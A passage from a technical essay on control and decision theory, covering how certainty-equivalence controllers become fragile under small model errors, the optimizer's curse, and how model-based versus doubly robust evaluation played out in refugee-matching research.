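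## If treating the estimate as true is provably efficient, how can it also be fragile?

Control theorists have proved that certainty equivalence uses data efficiently. Mania and colleagues show that for LQR and LQG, a sufficiently small parameter error of size ε adds a cost of order ε², so making the model ten times more accurate cuts the excess cost by a factor of a hundred. The shift register with a small control penalty meets the conditions of their LQR theorem, but an error of 1 per cent can destabilise it. The two results are consistent because the theorem applies only to errors below a limit that depends on the problem.

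### Why small errors are cheap

The best gain K* minimises the true cost, so the cost curve is flat at K* and a small change in the gain affects the cost only to second order. The computed gain K̂ changes smoothly with the estimated model, so a model error of ε shifts the gain by roughly a constant times ε and raises the cost by roughly a constant times ε².

An exact formula shows where this argument stops working. With one state variable and one actuator,

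excess cost = v × (R + BᵀMB)(K̂ − K*)²

where v is the variance of the state when K̂ runs on the real system. For the first section's example, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t) + w(t) with no control penalty, this is v × 4(α − 1)². As α goes from 1 to 1.5, the factor 4(α − 1)² only rises from 0 to 1, but v grows without limit. The ε² law treats v as a constant, so it cannot show how close the loop is to instability.

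Mania and colleagues follow the error from the model to the Riccati solution M, then to the gain, then to the cost. The constant in front of ε² grows with the size of A, B, M and K, and with the time disturbances take to die out in the best closed loop. It also grows if actions can barely move the state in some direction, or if the penalties in Q and R are very unequal. One version of the constant contains the 15th power of a number larger than the norms of A, B, M and K, and the LQG version contains a 26th power.

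No single limit on the estimation error ε works for every problem. If the true system is x(t+1) = x(t) + εu(t) + w(t), an estimate that is wrong by only ε may put the actuator's strength at zero. No policy then stabilises the model, and the Riccati equation has no solution. Mania and colleagues reconcile their theorem with Doyle's result in the same way. A guaranteed gain margin would have to hold for every LQG problem, whereas their limit depends on the particular problem.

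### How a fragile problem shrinks the guarantee

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, give a version in which everything depends on M. They scale the problem so that the noise has variance 1, R is the identity and Q is at least as large. If ‖M‖ is the largest eigenvalue of M, the errors in A and B must each be below

1/(54‖M‖⁵)

and the excess cost is then at most 142‖M‖⁸ε².

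The table compares this limit with the error that actually destabilises the loop. The first row uses x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with Q = R = 1. The other rows use the shift register with cost (x1 − x2)² + ρ(x1² + x2² + u²), divided by ρ to meet the scaling conditions.

| Problem | ‖M‖ after scaling | Error covered by the theorem | Underestimate of actuator strength that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
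| One variable | 4.2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49 |
| Shift register, ρ = 0.01 | 210 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.17 |
| Shift register, ρ = 0.0001 | 20,000 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.017 |

A smaller control penalty makes the shift register more fragile, and the theorem's limit shrinks too. The limit is also extremely conservative, even for the robust problem in the first row. For that problem, the constant 142‖M‖⁸ is about 15 million, while the actual loss from small errors is at most about 39ε². The theorem therefore establishes the ε² law, but its constants are of little use for deciding whether a particular model is good enough.

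Policies that allow for model error have a weaker guarantee, but it holds for larger errors. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) fit a model, bound its error and compute a policy that stabilises every system within that error bound. The bound on excess cost is proportional to ε instead of ε². For the one-variable problem above, the guarantee holds for errors up to 0.047, more than 3,000 times Simchowitz and Foster's limit. At 0.047, however, the bound on excess cost is about twice the best achievable cost.

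Estimation errors usually shrink like 1/√N with N experiments, so the guaranteed bound on excess cost falls like 1/N for certainty equivalence and like 1/√N for the robust method. In the survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) note that nobody knows whether the slower rate is inherent to robustness or due to a weakness of the proof. In the simulations of Dean and colleagues, certainty equivalence needed a more accurate model than the robust method, but performed better once it had one.

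The restriction to small errors also appears outside linear control. In *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024) study nonlinear systems without disturbances, where the policy plans a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon. Stability again requires the model error to be below a threshold, which depends on the horizon. A longer horizon improves their guarantee if the model is perfect, but with an imperfect model, their bound on the worst-case cost can be smallest at an intermediate horizon.

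### Learning while the system runs

So far the engineer has collected data first and then fixed a policy. If the engineer instead keeps updating the model while controlling the system, theorists measure performance by regret, which is the total cost over T steps minus T times the lowest achievable average cost per step.

To learn how the actuator works, the policy has to add random probing to its actions. Suppose the probing has variance s². It adds a cost of about s² per step, or Ts² in total. The squared estimation error after T steps is about 1/(s²T), and by the ε² law the excess cost per step is of the same order. Over T steps the two costs add up to roughly

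Ts² + 1/s²

which is smallest when s² = 1/√T. Regret is then of order √T, so the average excess cost per step falls like 1/√T. If the excess cost were proportional to ε instead, the same calculation would give a regret of order T^(2/3).

Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can improve on √T regret in general, which disproved a conjecture that regret could grow only logarithmically. The obstacle is that, as the previous section explained, some systems with different optimal policies cannot be told apart using data recorded under a fixed linear policy. To distinguish them, a learner has to deviate from the policy that looks best, and those deviations add to its regret.

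With d_x state variables and d_u actuators, the best possible regret is of order √(d_u² d_x T), up to logarithmic factors, and a simple form of certainty equivalence achieves it. But the upper bound also contains ‖M‖ to the power 5.5, and the algorithm must start with a policy that already stabilises the unknown system.

### How much data does a fragile problem need?

Upper bounds like these can't show whether a fragile problem needs more data or the proof is loose. Lee and colleagues answer this question with a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that turns recorded data into a linear policy. The bound also covers policies that use a window of past observations, as is common in reinforcement learning.

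The bound combines two quantities, H and FI. H measures how sensitive the cost is to the parameters. If the engineer designs the policy for an estimate that is off by ε in a single parameter, the excess cost is about ½Hε². FI is the Fisher information in one recorded trajectory, which measures how sharply the data distinguish the true parameter from nearby values. With N trajectories, the variance of a good estimate is about 1/(N × FI).

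Substituting this variance for ε² gives the expected excess cost of certainty equivalence:

½ H/(N × FI)

With several unknown parameters, H and FI become matrices, and H/FI becomes Tr(H FI⁻¹). We can read this trace as the sum, over separate directions in parameter space, of sensitivity divided by information. A parameter that is hard to estimate from the data does no harm if the cost doesn't depend on it.

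Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every algorithm has an excess cost of at least

¼ Tr(H FI⁻¹)/N

on some system close to the true one. The words "close to" are necessary. If the algorithm only had to work on one known system, it could ignore the data and return that system's best policy. If it had to work on every possible system, the requirement would be hopeless. Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, show that the worst-case excess cost over all stable one-variable systems is infinite, because the actuator can be arbitrarily weak.

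When the problem is easy, treating the estimate as true adds little cost. In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t) + w(t), suppose b = 1 is the only unknown parameter and we record n steps under the policy u = −2x. The sensitivity is H = 8. The actions have variance 4, and the Fisher information per step is also 4. The expected excess cost is therefore about 1/n, which after 100 steps is 1 per cent of the best achievable cost.

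With 10 steps the formula gives 10 per cent, but it no longer describes all the outcomes. The estimate of b then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and in roughly 2 per cent of cases it falls below 0.67, which makes the loop unstable and the cost unbounded. Lee and colleagues likewise require N to exceed a minimum that depends on the problem, and they acknowledge that their estimate of this minimum is not tight.

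### The ε² law in a Doyle-like problem

Their main example is the discrete-time relative of Doyle's system described earlier, in which a small number r is both the control penalty and the variance of the sensor noise. The actuator's strength is unknown. For small r, the sensitivity is

H ≈ 2048 r^(−3/2)

Under a fixed stabilising policy, the Fisher information approaches a constant as r goes to 0. The excess cost after N trajectories is therefore proportional to 1/(N r^(3/2)), while the best achievable cost approaches 29. If r is 100 times smaller, reaching the same excess cost takes 1,000 times as many trajectories.

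This figure still understates the difficulty, because the loop becomes unstable when the actuator exceeds its assumed strength by a fraction of about r/8. If the actual error is a fraction f of this critical error, a calculation for small r gives

excess cost ≈ 16√r × f²/(1 − f)

The ε² law gives only 16√r × f². The table compares the two for r = 0.0001, where the critical error is about 0.001 per cent and the best achievable cost is about 30.

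| Error as a share of the critical error | Excess cost according to the ε² law | Actual excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 16 |
| 100% | 0.16 | unbounded |

The ε² law predicts an excess cost of about half a per cent at the point where the system becomes unstable. This predicted excess is proportional to √r, so it gets smaller as r shrinks, even though the problem becomes more fragile.

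For the policy to be reliably stable, in the sense that the critical error is at least three standard deviations away, N × FI must be at least 576/r². This requirement grows by a factor of 10,000 when r falls by a factor of 100, whereas the excess cost grows by a factor of 1,000. With enough data to meet the requirement at r = 0.0001, the expected excess cost is less than 0.1 per cent of the best achievable cost. Certainty equivalence is therefore nearly optimal once it is reliably stable, but it needs an enormous amount of data to reach that point.

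Lee and colleagues conclude that certainty equivalence is asymptotically optimal even for problems like this one, because as N grows, its excess cost falls at the same rate as the lower bound. The factors of ½ and ¼ differ, so the proof rules out a faster rate but not a method with half the excess cost. With less data, a cautious policy can easily do better. Lee and colleagues point out that on a sufficiently small set of similar systems, a fixed robust policy that ignores the data has a bounded excess cost.

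### Sensitivity and information can move separately

In a second example, the state is a position x1 and a velocity x2, and the sensor reads x2 − ξx1. As ξ approaches 0, the sensor comes to measure only velocity, and the position can no longer be inferred from its readings. The transfer function has two poles at 1, meaning it becomes infinite there, and a zero at 1 + ξ that approaches them.

The unknown parameter describes how the position affects the velocity. Lee and colleagues prove that H grows at least like 1/ξ⁷, while the information from running the optimal policy grows at most like 1/ξ³. Halving ξ therefore multiplies the lower bound on the excess cost by about 16. The best achievable cost also grows, by a factor of up to 8, so this problem is hard even for an engineer who knows the system exactly. But the excess cost grows faster, and for a fixed amount of data it exceeds the best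 achievable cost as ξ shrinks.

Sensitivity can also rise while information falls. In a third example, the sensor reads x1 + s x2, and the unknown parameter is the rate at which x1 carries over to the next step. For large s, the best achievable cost approaches 28, the sensitivity is about 86s, and the information per step is about 18.6/s². The expected excess cost after n steps is about 2.3s³/n, so doubling s requires eight times as much data to reach the same excess cost. Adding probing noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the actions makes the data about ten times as informative, but the excess cost still grows as s³.

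The choice of sensor can therefore depend on how much data the engineer will have. In a variant of the third example with a different disturbance, raising s from 0 to 3 lowers both the best achievable cost and the sensitivity, but also slows learning. Lee and colleagues find that the best s increases with the amount of data, so a sensor that would be ideal for a known system may be a poor choice when the engineer has to identify the system from little data.

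### When more data does not help

The lower bound assumes that the family of models contains the true system. Lee and colleagues consider a version of the Doyle-like problem where it doesn't. In the true system, the action affects only the second state variable, with a strength of 1. The engineer's model fixes that strength at 1 + ε and also allows an effect on the first variable, which the engineer estimates from the data. As data accumulates, the estimate converges to the true value of zero, but the excess cost levels off at a level proportional to ε²H. That level grows without limit as r approaches 0.

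The size of ε matters less here than the part of the model it affects. If the engineer had fixed the strength too low by more than about r/8, the loop would be unstable even with infinite data. For r = 0.0001, that is an error of about 1 part in 80,000, far smaller than the errors engineers normally ignore when they choose a linear model.

### Systems that need exponentially more data

A correctly specified problem can require a prohibitive amount of data even when the state is measured exactly. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) constructs a chain of n state variables. The action enters at the far end, and each link passes on only a fraction μ of what it receives. The first variable never decays by itself, random noise keeps disturbing it, and the last link's effect on it has either a positive or a negative sign.

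A policy that gets this sign wrong pushes the first variable the wrong way, so no algorithm can stabilise the system reliably without learning the sign. But an action has shrunk by a factor of μⁿ by the time it reaches the first variable, where the noise has variance 1. If μ = 1/2, the actions have variance at most 1, and the algorithm may fail 5 per cent of the time, their theorem gives these minimum numbers of steps:

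| Variables in the chain | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 260 billion |

The difficulty here is a lack of information, not a cost that is highly sensitive to small errors. Tsiamis and colleagues also give an example of the opposite kind, built around a chain of integrators in which each variable accumulates the one before it, as position accumulates velocity. Noise and probing build up along the chain, so experiments add heavily to the control cost. The regret still grows like √T, but its coefficient grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

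These results are consistent with the theorems whose bounds grow only polynomially with the number of state variables, because those bounds also contain "system constants" such as ‖M‖. Tsiamis and colleagues show that these constants can grow exponentially with the dimension. They also show that if the couplings between variables are not too weak, the data requirement is at most exponential in the controllability index, the number of steps before actions can reach every part of the state. A system with many variables and enough actuators can therefore be easy to learn.

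In the first chain, noise enters only at one end, which makes the links hard to identify. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) showed that any algorithm needs exponentially many samples to identify some linear systems. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation could remain this hard when noise excites every variable. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems for which it does. They can be easy to identify, but the number of samples needed to stabilise them still grows exponentially with the dimension. A model that is accurate by ordinary statistical standards may therefore be too inaccurate for control.

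### What a practitioner can infer from an efficiency theorem

An efficiency theorem describes how quickly the excess cost falls once the model is accurate enough. It supports collecting more data and using certainty equivalence when the estimation error is far below the level that would destabilise the loop. It doesn't show that a particular dataset makes the error that small, and the constants in the proofs are usually too conservative for checking this.

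The engineer can learn more by computing the policy from the fitted model and checking whether it stabilizes other models that fit the data about equally well. If it fails to stabilize some of them, the ε² law is not a reason to trust it. Comparing H with FI then shows which parameter the next experiment should target, and Lee and colleagues provide code for evaluating both. These checks cannot detect an effect that every model in the chosen family leaves out.

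The theorems also concern excess cost, not disappointment. Take x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with Q = R = 1, and suppose the engineer estimates the growth factor as 1.99. The promised cost is 4.198, the delivered cost is 4.237 and the best achievable cost is 4.236. The excess cost is only 0.0007, but the disappointment is 0.039, more than 50 times as large. The true cost is flat around the best policy, so a small error in the policy barely raises it. But a small error in the parameters does shift the model's forecast, generally by an amount proportional to ε. As the estimate improves, the policy can therefore become almost optimal long before the forecast is equally accurate.

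## Why does the model overstate the performance of the policy optimised on it?

At the end of the previous section, an engineer estimated a growth factor as 1.99 instead of 2, which made the forecast too optimistic by 0.039. An estimate of 2.01 would have made it too pessimistic by 0.037. When both errors are equally likely, they almost cancel, and the average disappointment is only 0.0006. This single error moved the forecasts for all sensible policies in the same direction, so it did not make one policy look much better than another. But when the forecasts for different options have separate errors, the option with the best forecast is likely to be one whose forecast is too optimistic.

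### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company compares several projects. Project i has a true value μ(i), and the company's estimate of it, V(i), is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The company chooses the project with the highest estimate.

1. V(chosen) is at least V(best), because no project has a higher estimate than the chosen one.
2. V(best) is right on average, so the average of V(chosen) is at least μ(best).
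3. μ(chosen) is at most μ(best), because no project is better than the best one.

Writing E for the average over many repetitions, we get

E[V(chosen)] ≥ μ(best) ≥ E[μ(chosen)]

On average, the promised value is therefore at least the best achievable value, which is at least the delivered value. The same argument applies to policies if the model's forecast for each fixed policy is unbiased. For costs, the inequalities are reversed.

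*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) stated this theorem and named the effect. Harrison and March had described it in 1984 as "postdecision surprise", and in 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote about the related "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) applies the auction term to policies and calls the effect an instance of regression to the mean.

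The bias can be large. If three projects are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This bias grows slowly with the number of projects, to 1.54 for ten, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

If the projects differ in value, the bias is smaller, because a truly better project is chosen more often. The table shows three projects with the same unit errors as before.

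| True values | Promised | Best achievable | Delivered | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 1.84 | 0.21 |

Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the middle case, which they attributed to a simulation error in their 2007 correction. The 0.22 equals the amount by which the promised value exceeds the best achievable value. It leaves out the 0.32 that the company loses on average by sometimes choosing a worse project. The uncorrected figures still appear in later work, such as Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

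The bias vanishes only if the best option has the highest estimate every time, as the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. If several options tie for best, their estimates must also agree every time. Correlated errors bring us closer to that case. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each overestimated or underestimated by the same fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the winner's average overestimate is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. The growth factor example was close to this case.

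A company can be disappointed by a project and still have been right to choose it. In the middle row of the table, picking a project at random would deliver 0 on average, so choosing the highest estimate is well worth it. The choice gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose one well-understood project is known to be worth 0.5, and ten speculative ones are worth 0 but have estimates with unit errors. The company will choose a speculative project 97.5 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull noisy estimates towards a prior expectation before comparing them.

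### Disappointment without noisy estimates

In the fragile problems from the earlier sections, the model overstates the policy's performance for a different reason. In the café example, the baker overdoes every change by 5 per cent (α = 1.05). If the café repeats a fraction k of today's deviation in tomorrow's order, the optimal policy under the model has k = 1.

| Fraction k | Promised cost | Delivered cost |
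|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 2 | unbounded |

This example has only one model, with one fixed error. Its forecast is exactly right for k = 0 and slightly too pessimistic for k = 0.5 and k = 0.9. The forecast fails only for the policy that the optimisation selects, because that policy is at the edge of stability.

An error in the other direction also raises the cost. If the baker underdoes every change by 5 per cent, the delivered cost of the optimal policy is 2.03. The promised cost of 2 is the best achievable for every α, so no error can bring the delivered cost below it. Model errors that average out to zero therefore still raise the average cost.

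### The usual defences

Researchers who optimise a policy on historical data usually want to report how much it would improve on current practice. In model-based evaluation, they use a fitted model to predict what would have happened under the new policy. Many of them know about the optimizer's curse and give reasons why it shouldn't affect their results. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected four such reasons:

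- The model is accurate on data held back from training, stable when refitted, and well calibrated, so that events with a predicted probability of 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time.
- The historical data come from random assignment.
- The family of models is rich enough to contain the truth.
- One sample trains the model that chooses the policy, and a separate sample trains the model that evaluates it.

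The last defence, sample splitting, does stop the evaluation from reusing the random errors that influenced the choice. But both models can share a systematic error. With separate samples, we have

average promise − delivered value = the evaluation model's average error on the actions that the new policy takes

A model's average error on the historical data can be low even when its error is large on the actions that the new policy takes all the time, as with the factory machine that had rarely run at high speed.

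### A straight line fitted to a tent

Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this with an outcome that depends on a single number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. For example, the peak could be at t = 0.99 with a height of 1.

The historical doses are random and spread evenly over the whole range. The researchers observe infinitely many of them, without noise, and fit a line through the origin by least squares. Its slope is the average of t times the outcome, divided by the average of t², which comes to

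(1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995

The line keeps rising, so the best dose under the model is t = 1. The model predicts an outcome of 0.995 there, but the actual outcome is 0. The best achievable outcome is 1, at a dose of 0.99, so both the loss and the disappointment are almost as large as they could be.

The line nevertheless fits very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, and explains 96 per cent of the variation in outcomes. More data can't help, because the researchers already have an infinite amount. Sample splitting can't help either, because every random half of the data gives the same line. Random assignment covers the doses beyond the peak, but they make up only 1 per cent of the data and barely affect the fit.

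Bastani and colleagues also describe the line as well calibrated, but this holds only under a coarse check. If we sort the predictions into ten equal groups, the top group has an average prediction of 0.945 and an average outcome of 0.909, which looks acceptable. But for doses above 0.99, the average prediction is 0.99 and the average outcome is 0.5. A researcher who examined the data near the recommended dose would find the problem immediately.

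They concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely when the treatment is a single number. But they argue that real problems have many personal characteristics and many possible treatments, so there are far more rare combinations in which a simple model can be wrong, and it is harder to check them all by eye.

### When the model family is correct

A more flexible model would fit the tent perfectly, but flexible models need regularisation, a penalty or restriction that keeps them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show in their second construction that regularisation can create the same bias even when the model family contains the true model.

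Suppose an agency can send refugees to location A or location B. Each person has a trait x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The true outcome is bx plus noise, wherever the person lives, so no assignment policy can improve the average outcome. The model allows the effect of the trait to differ between locations:

predicted outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

where t is 0 for A and 1 for B. The true coefficients are 0, b and 0.

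In the past, the agency sent almost everyone to B. For those people tx equals x, so the data give a clear estimate of the sum β₂ + β₃ = b but provide little information about the two coefficients separately. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalised sum is b² if one coefficient gets all of b but only b²/2 if they split it evenly, so ridge regression sets each to b/2.

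The fitted model now predicts bx in B and bx/2 in A, so moving people with a negative x to A appears to halve their disadvantage. The computed policy therefore sends them to A and everyone else to B, and the model predicts an average outcome of about 0.20b. The actual average is 0, as it would be under any other policy, so the loss is zero even though the disappointment is large.

Sample splitting fails again because a regression on a fresh sample makes nearly the same even split. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the prediction error on historical data can go to zero and the estimates can become perfectly stable while the overstatement stays above 0.13b. For this result, they let A's share of the data shrink as the sample grows and reduce the penalty only slowly. If the share were fixed and the penalty went to zero, the bias would eventually disappear. They acknowledge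 that a correct model family removes the problem in the limit, but researchers have to evaluate policies with finite data.

### How common is model-based evaluation?

Bastani and colleagues ran a keyword search over ten years of the journal *Management Science*, which returned 875 papers. A language model narrowed these to 111 by their titles and abstracts. The researchers read those in full and kept the 55 that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the policy, and 35 of the 53 used the same model they had optimised it on.

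Of the 53 papers, 25 defended the evaluation by pointing to the model's accuracy and 19 by pointing to its stability. Only 4 trained a separate evaluation model on separate data. Nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. Simple models such as linear regression appeared in 35 papers and machine learning in 5.

The sample is not representative of all research on decisions, because the search looked for papers whose abstracts advertised an estimated gain. We also can't infer from it how much any particular paper overstated its gain. Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, argue on theoretical grounds that the bias affects many marketing decisions, including A/B tests, pricing and personalised targeting. The bias is also well known in investment portfolios.

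### A simulation in which no policy can help

Bastani and colleagues used refugee matching as a realistic test. In 2018, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others proposed in *Science* that resettlement agencies could use machine learning to predict where each refugee would find work, then assign people to locations to maximise total predicted employment. Published model-based estimates of the gain in employment range from 22 to 75 per cent.

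The simulation copies the American setting of the 2018 proposal, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to place. Each refugee's probability of finding a job is the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Some people are more employable and some places have more jobs, but no person is especially suited to any place. If two refugees swap locations, one gains as much as the other loses, so all assignments that fill every location have the same expected employment.

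With gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model used in 2018, the model-based evaluation put the gains at around 60 per cent. The optimizer's curse makes such a large figure less surprising. A separate model for each location gives every refugee 43 predictions with largely separate errors, and the highest of 43 independent normal errors is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above their mean. Capacity limits mean that some refugees don't get the location with their highest prediction, but the assignment still tends to use predictions that are too high.

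Two other kinds of model overstated the gain less in this simulation, though the ranking changed under other settings. The paper also evaluates the policy with models refitted to random resamples of the training data, as another refugee-matching team had done. This reduced the bias for the boosted trees but left it large, and it didn't help at all for a regularised regression.

The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation would have reported a large gain whether or not one existed. Bastani and colleagues say it does not prove that the real matching policies are ineffective.

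### Evaluating a policy without trusting the model

Inverse probability weighting, or IPW, avoids predictions altogether. It uses only people who happened to receive in the past what the new policy would have given them, and counts each one in proportion to how unlikely that was:

estimated value = (1/N) × the sum of Yᵢ/pᵢ over the people whose past treatment matches the policy

Here Yᵢ is the observed outcome and pᵢ is the probability that person i would receive the treatment that the new policy recommends. If pᵢ is 1 in 10, person i has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the sum and counts ten times when they do. On average, each person therefore contributes the outcome they would have under the new policy.

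This is valid if we know the probabilities, if every recommended treatment had some chance of occurring, and if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The policy must also come from other data. Otherwise the optimisation can favour policies whose matching cases happened to turn out well, and the optimizer's curse returns.

The drawback is high variance. Suppose 1,000 refugees are each equally likely to be sent to any of 43 locations. Only about 23 of them will have gone where the new policy would have sent them. If a third of those 23 have jobs, the estimated employment rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a policy that raised employment from 34 to 44 per cent would be hard to distinguish from one that did nothing.

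The doubly robust form, also called augmented IPW, combines weighting with a model. It starts from the model's prediction for everyone under the new policy, then uses the matching cases to correct it:

estimated value = the average of [predictionᵢ + (Yᵢ − predictionᵢ)/pᵢ if person i's past treatment matches the policy]

In the example with locations A and B, the model's predictions under the new policy average 0.20b. The people with negative x who actually went to A did worse than predicted, and their weighted errors average −0.20b. The two averages sum to 0, the true value. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it converges to the truth if either the probabilities or the model is right.

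A good model reduces the variance by making the errors smaller, but the variance can still be large when a treatment is rare. Suppose b = 1, the noise has variance 1, and 1 per cent of refugees went to A. Among 1,000 refugees, only about five have a negative x and went to A. The doubly robust estimate then has a standard error of 0.25, larger than the bias of 0.20 it is supposed to correct. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 25,000 refugees.

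Bastani and colleagues argue that many applications fall into this range, which they call "medium data": enough data to train a model that passes the standard checks, but too little for a precise estimate without a model. The biased estimate then looks stable and convincing, while the unbiased one is too noisy to reveal the bias.

Both methods can also go wrong when researchers have to estimate the probabilities. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested several evaluation methods on rules that treat a fixed share of people. Replacing the exact probabilities with estimates raised the failure rate of simple weighting from 6 per cent of test settings to between 37 and 63 per cent, but hardly affected the doubly robust method.

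Li also tested using the same data to choose and evaluate a policy. Training only the outcome model on separate data made the estimates of the policy's performance even more optimistic. Learning the policy itself on separate data cut the bias by 58 to 92 per cent in settings where the effects were known. However, the estimate then describes policies learned from part of the data, which can differ from the policy learned from all of it. Li generated the historical treatment decisions artificially, so these percentages may not hold for real records.

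### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee-matching researchers. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with model-free and doubly robust estimates from real American records. They regard the historical placements as close to random because the agency made them without considering expected employment.

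The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Actual employment was about 34 per cent in both datasets. "Pooled" means that the researchers merged the smallest locations into one to reduce the variance.

| Data and models | Model-based | Doubly robust | IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 analysis | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
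| Original 2018 analysis, pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| 2016 arrivals, newer models | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| 2016 arrivals, newer models, pooled | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. The point estimates support this conclusion. The doubly robust estimate was higher than the model-based one in seven of the ten versions of the analysis, whereas a strong winner's curse should have made it consistently lower.

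The intervals are too wide to show whether the model overstates the gain. In the first row, the doubly robust interval contains the promised gain of 13.2 points, but also gains of 5 points and zero. The ten versions aren't independent confirmations, because they reuse two overlapping sets of refugees. The results make it unlikely that the whole gain is fictitious, as it was in the simulation, but the overstatement could still be substantial.

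Both sides cite regularisation but draw opposite conclusions from it. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it made their models' predictions conservative. If a model pulls its predictions towards the average, it understates how much better one location is than another for a given person, and the true gain can then exceed the predicted gain. In the ridge example, however, regularisation made the model predict a difference between locations where none existed. The penalty and the data determine which effect is larger, so the use of a regularised model is not evidence for or against a reported gain.

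### A randomised trial

A trial can directly measure the gain a policy delivers. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Switzerland. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave each of about 2,000 refugee cases either an algorithmic recommendation or one that imitated the usual procedure. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind a case had received. The two groups had separate but identical quotas for the 26 cantons, so the algorithm could not succeed just by sending more people to places with more jobs.

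Over the first three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3 per cent of months. The algorithm raised this share by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10 per cent, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points. The matching policy therefore helped, though the data are compatible with a very small benefit.

The model-based forecast for Switzerland in 2018 was that optimised placement would raise employment in the third year from 15 to 26 per cent, a gain of 11 points. The closest measure in the trial, employment in the 36th month, rose by only 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5.

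We can't attribute the whole gap to the optimizer's curse, because the 2018 forecast was for a less restricted policy than the one the authority deployed. The forecast assumed that the algorithm could place a whole year's arrivals at once and exploit links between nationalities and cantons. In the trial, the algorithm had to place cases one by one, with fewer predictors and under quotas that ruled out most of those links.

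A fairer test compares the deployed policy's results with its own forecast. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked. The trial measured a gain of 3.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7, so there is no sign that the models overstated the gain for this group. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and singling out the period with the best results also selects for favourable error. They had, though, warned in their plan that the pandemic might upset the predictions.

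For the refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, the models also predicted a gain, but the trial found no detectable effect. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic having changed the labour market on which the models were trained. IPW on the older records could not have revealed this change, because it replaces the model's guesses about other placements with real outcomes from the same past labour market.

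## Do fragile problems arise in practice, or only when someone builds them?

Hardt and Recht's recipe starts from a bad gain and works backwards to a cost that makes it optimal, and Lee and colleagues concede that their version of Doyle's system is contrived. Fragile problems may therefore arise only when someone builds them. One way to test this is to take problems that people formulated for other reasons, change the numbers slightly and see what happens to the optimal solutions.

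### Ninety linear programs

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. A refinery might use one to decide how much of each crude oil to buy. NETLIB is a public collection of linear programs that researchers use to test solvers. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied 90 of these problems.

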